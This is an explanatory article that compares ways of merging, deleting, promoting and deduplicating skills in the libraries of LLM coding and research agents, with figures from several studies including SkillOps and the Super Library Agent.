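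TVP's tools show how arguments accumulate. One tool first computed only height ratios. A later version took the dimension as an argument so it could also handle widths, and a third added conditions for choosing which objects to include. Each new version covers more questions but gives the model more arguments to set correctly.

However, total code length doesn't account for any skill descriptions the agent has to read. If the agent sees a list of all its skills, merging two of them removes one description, or about 100 tokens, from every request, regardless of how often the agent calls the merged skill. The length rule also ignores correctness, so a short, popular function with a mistake would pass.

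Sung and colleagues use a version of the criterion that measures how predictable the code is to a language model:

description length = −log p(library) − sum of log p(file | code it imports) over all files

Here, p is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of code. With base-2 logarithms, a token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, while a token with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. Familiar boilerplate therefore adds little to the total, even if it takes up many lines.

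Choosing the shortest description doesn't always make code easier to maintain. In their main test on websites, Sung and colleagues included Librarian, an earlier tool that reorganises finished programs. Librarian made eight versions of each set of websites and kept the working version with the shortest description. Its results had the lowest description length of any method, but some functions became more complicated, and the share of the code's complexity in functions with many branches rose from 10.3% to 13.5%.

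### Redirecting everything that used the originals

A function that works correctly can still break an application if the application calls it in the wrong way. The Super Library Agent updates earlier applications whenever it moves code into the shared library, so its results show both the value of this step and the risk. Sung and colleagues tested it on three sets of eight websites, with three trials per set. They then asked for a change that affected several websites in each set, and counted the lines added to make it:

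| Measure | Separate websites | Websites with a shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9,393 | 8,552 |
| Duplicated or redundant code | 16.0% | 9.9% |
| Score on functional tests | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Lines added for the later change | 936 | 256 |
| Requested behaviour that worked after the change | 81.9% | 80.0% |

The shared library made the initial code only 9% shorter, but the later change needed 73% fewer new lines because the agent could make much of it in one place. This reduction is the clearest measured benefit of consolidation. Functional scores before the change did not differ to a statistically significant degree. On code for reproducing research papers, the shared library made the initial code 5% shorter, but the researchers didn't test a later change.

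In an earlier version of the agent, using summaries to find shared code nearly doubled the size of the library, but the agent's score on the functional tests fell from 77.0% to 73.0%. The researchers attribute the decline to bugs the agent introduced while moving code. The final version therefore gives the agent a record of which code each library function replaced, along with the imports and callers it has to update. Without the list of callers, the agent scored lower and often left unused code behind.

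A shared library also spreads mistakes. Sung and colleagues warn that one faulty edit to a function affects every application that imports it. They recommend human review and stronger regression tests (checks that old behaviour still works) before anyone uses the method on important software.

Callers of a written skill may be harder to find. Another skill's instructions may refer to the old skill by name, or a user may invoke it with a slash command. Keeping the old name as a pointer to the merged skill would keep these calls working. The pointer should be left out of the list of skills given to the model, or the merger won't save any space there.

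### Merging compared with deletion and promotion

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* compared merging directly with two other ways of managing skills. Its agent made 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 attempts at each of 50 GPU programming problems. It kept a separate library of written lessons for each task. The researchers tested three OpenAI models under these rules:

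- Deletion removes a skill after five consecutive attempts in which the agent didn't select it.
- Merging combines a new skill with its closest neighbour if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- Promotion turns a skill into a standing rule that appears in every later prompt. To qualify, the skill must have been in use during at least one attempt that set a new best score.

The table gives the average improvement over a library with no management, as a percentage of that library's score:

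| Rule | Competitions | GPU problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2.5% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Promotion | 2.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Merging | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

All three rules helped every model on both sets of tasks. They did about equally well on the competitions, so deletion's overall lead comes almost entirely from the GPU problems. The paper gives no margins of error, and chance could explain some of the small differences between rules.

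With gpt-oss-120b, the oldest of the three models, competitions ended with an average of 31 skills with deletion and 312 without management. Deletion suits an agent working on a single task, because a lesson unused for five attempts may concern an approach the agent has abandoned. In a library for many different tasks, deletion would quickly remove rarely needed skills, as TroVE's trimming can.

The weaker result for merging may reflect how the agent wrote merged skills. The model was prompted to remove problem-specific details and replace repeated values with symbols, and the procedure had no step for testing the result. In one GPU problem, the original skill described a faster method as untested and acceptable only if it preserved 32-bit precision. In the merged skill, the agent was instructed to use the method if it met "the required PRECISION contract", with an unfilled placeholder in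 place of the 32-bit requirement and no warning that the method was untested.

In a competition on cleaning up scanned documents, one skill recorded exactly which expression lacked a closing parenthesis. After three merges, only general advice about matching brackets remained. The same error returned at attempt 79. At attempt 80, the agent retrieved the merged skill, left the faulty expression unchanged, and failed again.

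Promotion has a different weakness, because a standing rule stays in the prompt after the situation changes. In another competition, the agent promoted a lesson about LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. It later switched to a neural network, which produced all 14 new best scores after that, but the LightGBM rule stayed in every prompt.

Merging can also make a description less precise. If a library merges a skill for repairing dates with one for repairing currency values and describes the result as "cleans up columns", the new description lacks the words that would have matched either request. The merged skill may then become one of the "black-hole skills" that Chen and colleagues describe. Listing the original uses in the merged description would reduce the risk. SkillZip avoids such rewriting by retrieving only the relevant sections of each skill.

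### Size, faults and the value of cleaning up

A larger library may perform worse because it has more skills or because more of them are faulty. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) tried to separate these causes in *SkillOps*, using libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. They started with 229 real skills and filled the larger libraries with copies and deliberately damaged versions that had, for example, missing files or outdated references. Agents then planned 185 household tasks from ALFWorld. A plan succeeded only if it matched the reference sequence of actions exactly.

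In one condition, the share of faulty skills rose with library size from 15% to 90%. In the other, the paper describes a constant share of 50%. The table shows the percentage of successful plans:

| Agent | Rising faults, 200 skills | Rising faults, 2,000 skills | Fixed share, 200 skills | Fixed share, 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and embedding search | 43.4 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 35.9 |
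| Language-model planner | 51.0 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 52.4 |
| Search along dependencies | 44.1 | 42.0 | 42.7 | 49.0 |
| SkillWeaver, which repairs skills as it works | 41.6 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| SkillOps | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

When the share of faults stayed fixed, making the library ten times larger harmed only the agent that used keyword and embedding search. The other agents did slightly better, perhaps because the larger library offered them more candidates. When the share of faults rose, three of these agents lost only about 1 to 2 points instead of gaining.

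These results are weak evidence that size itself is harmless. The paper's list of library contents shows no faulty skills in the 200-skill library and a 50% share only in libraries of 500 or more, which contradicts the description of both conditions. The skills also come from SkillsBench, so few are likely to help with household chores.

SkillOps also scored high partly because it received structured details about each task that the other agents didn't. When Song and colleagues gave the same details to the language-model planner in a separate test with 200 skills, the planner and SkillOps both succeeded on 79.5% of tasks.

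The SkillOps merging rule is simpler than TVP's. It finds skills with identical bodies and keeps the most useful one, so it doesn't write or test anything new. Switching this rule off lowered success from 79.5% to 71.9% in a library of 200 skills. But the paper lists no duplicates at that size, so it's unclear what the rule could have improved. When Song and colleagues gave libraries cleaned by SkillOps to seven other agents, success rose by 0 to 2.9 points. Those figures include the effects of repairs and other maintenance as well as merging.

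Wang, Yao and colleagues compared their cleaned collection of 96,401 skills with the roughly 821,000 files they originally gathered. With their best combination of agent and model, success on SkillsBench was 22.6% with the cleaned collection, 14.9% with the original files and 9.2% with no skills. The difference between the two collections is about seven of 87 tasks, and the researchers treat it as only a rough indication. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of removing duplicates, because they filtered the skills for safety and licensing as well, and trained their search models on the cleaned collection. In Ratchet's much smaller library, removing either check for duplicates did no harm.

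Most duplicates in public collections don't require merging. The duplicate-removal step in *SkillCorpus* reduced 283,844 skills to 101,111, and matching fingerprints of content and names accounted for 93% of the removals. A maintainer can therefore start with this quick comparison and limit the slower work of rewriting and retesting to the skills that remain.
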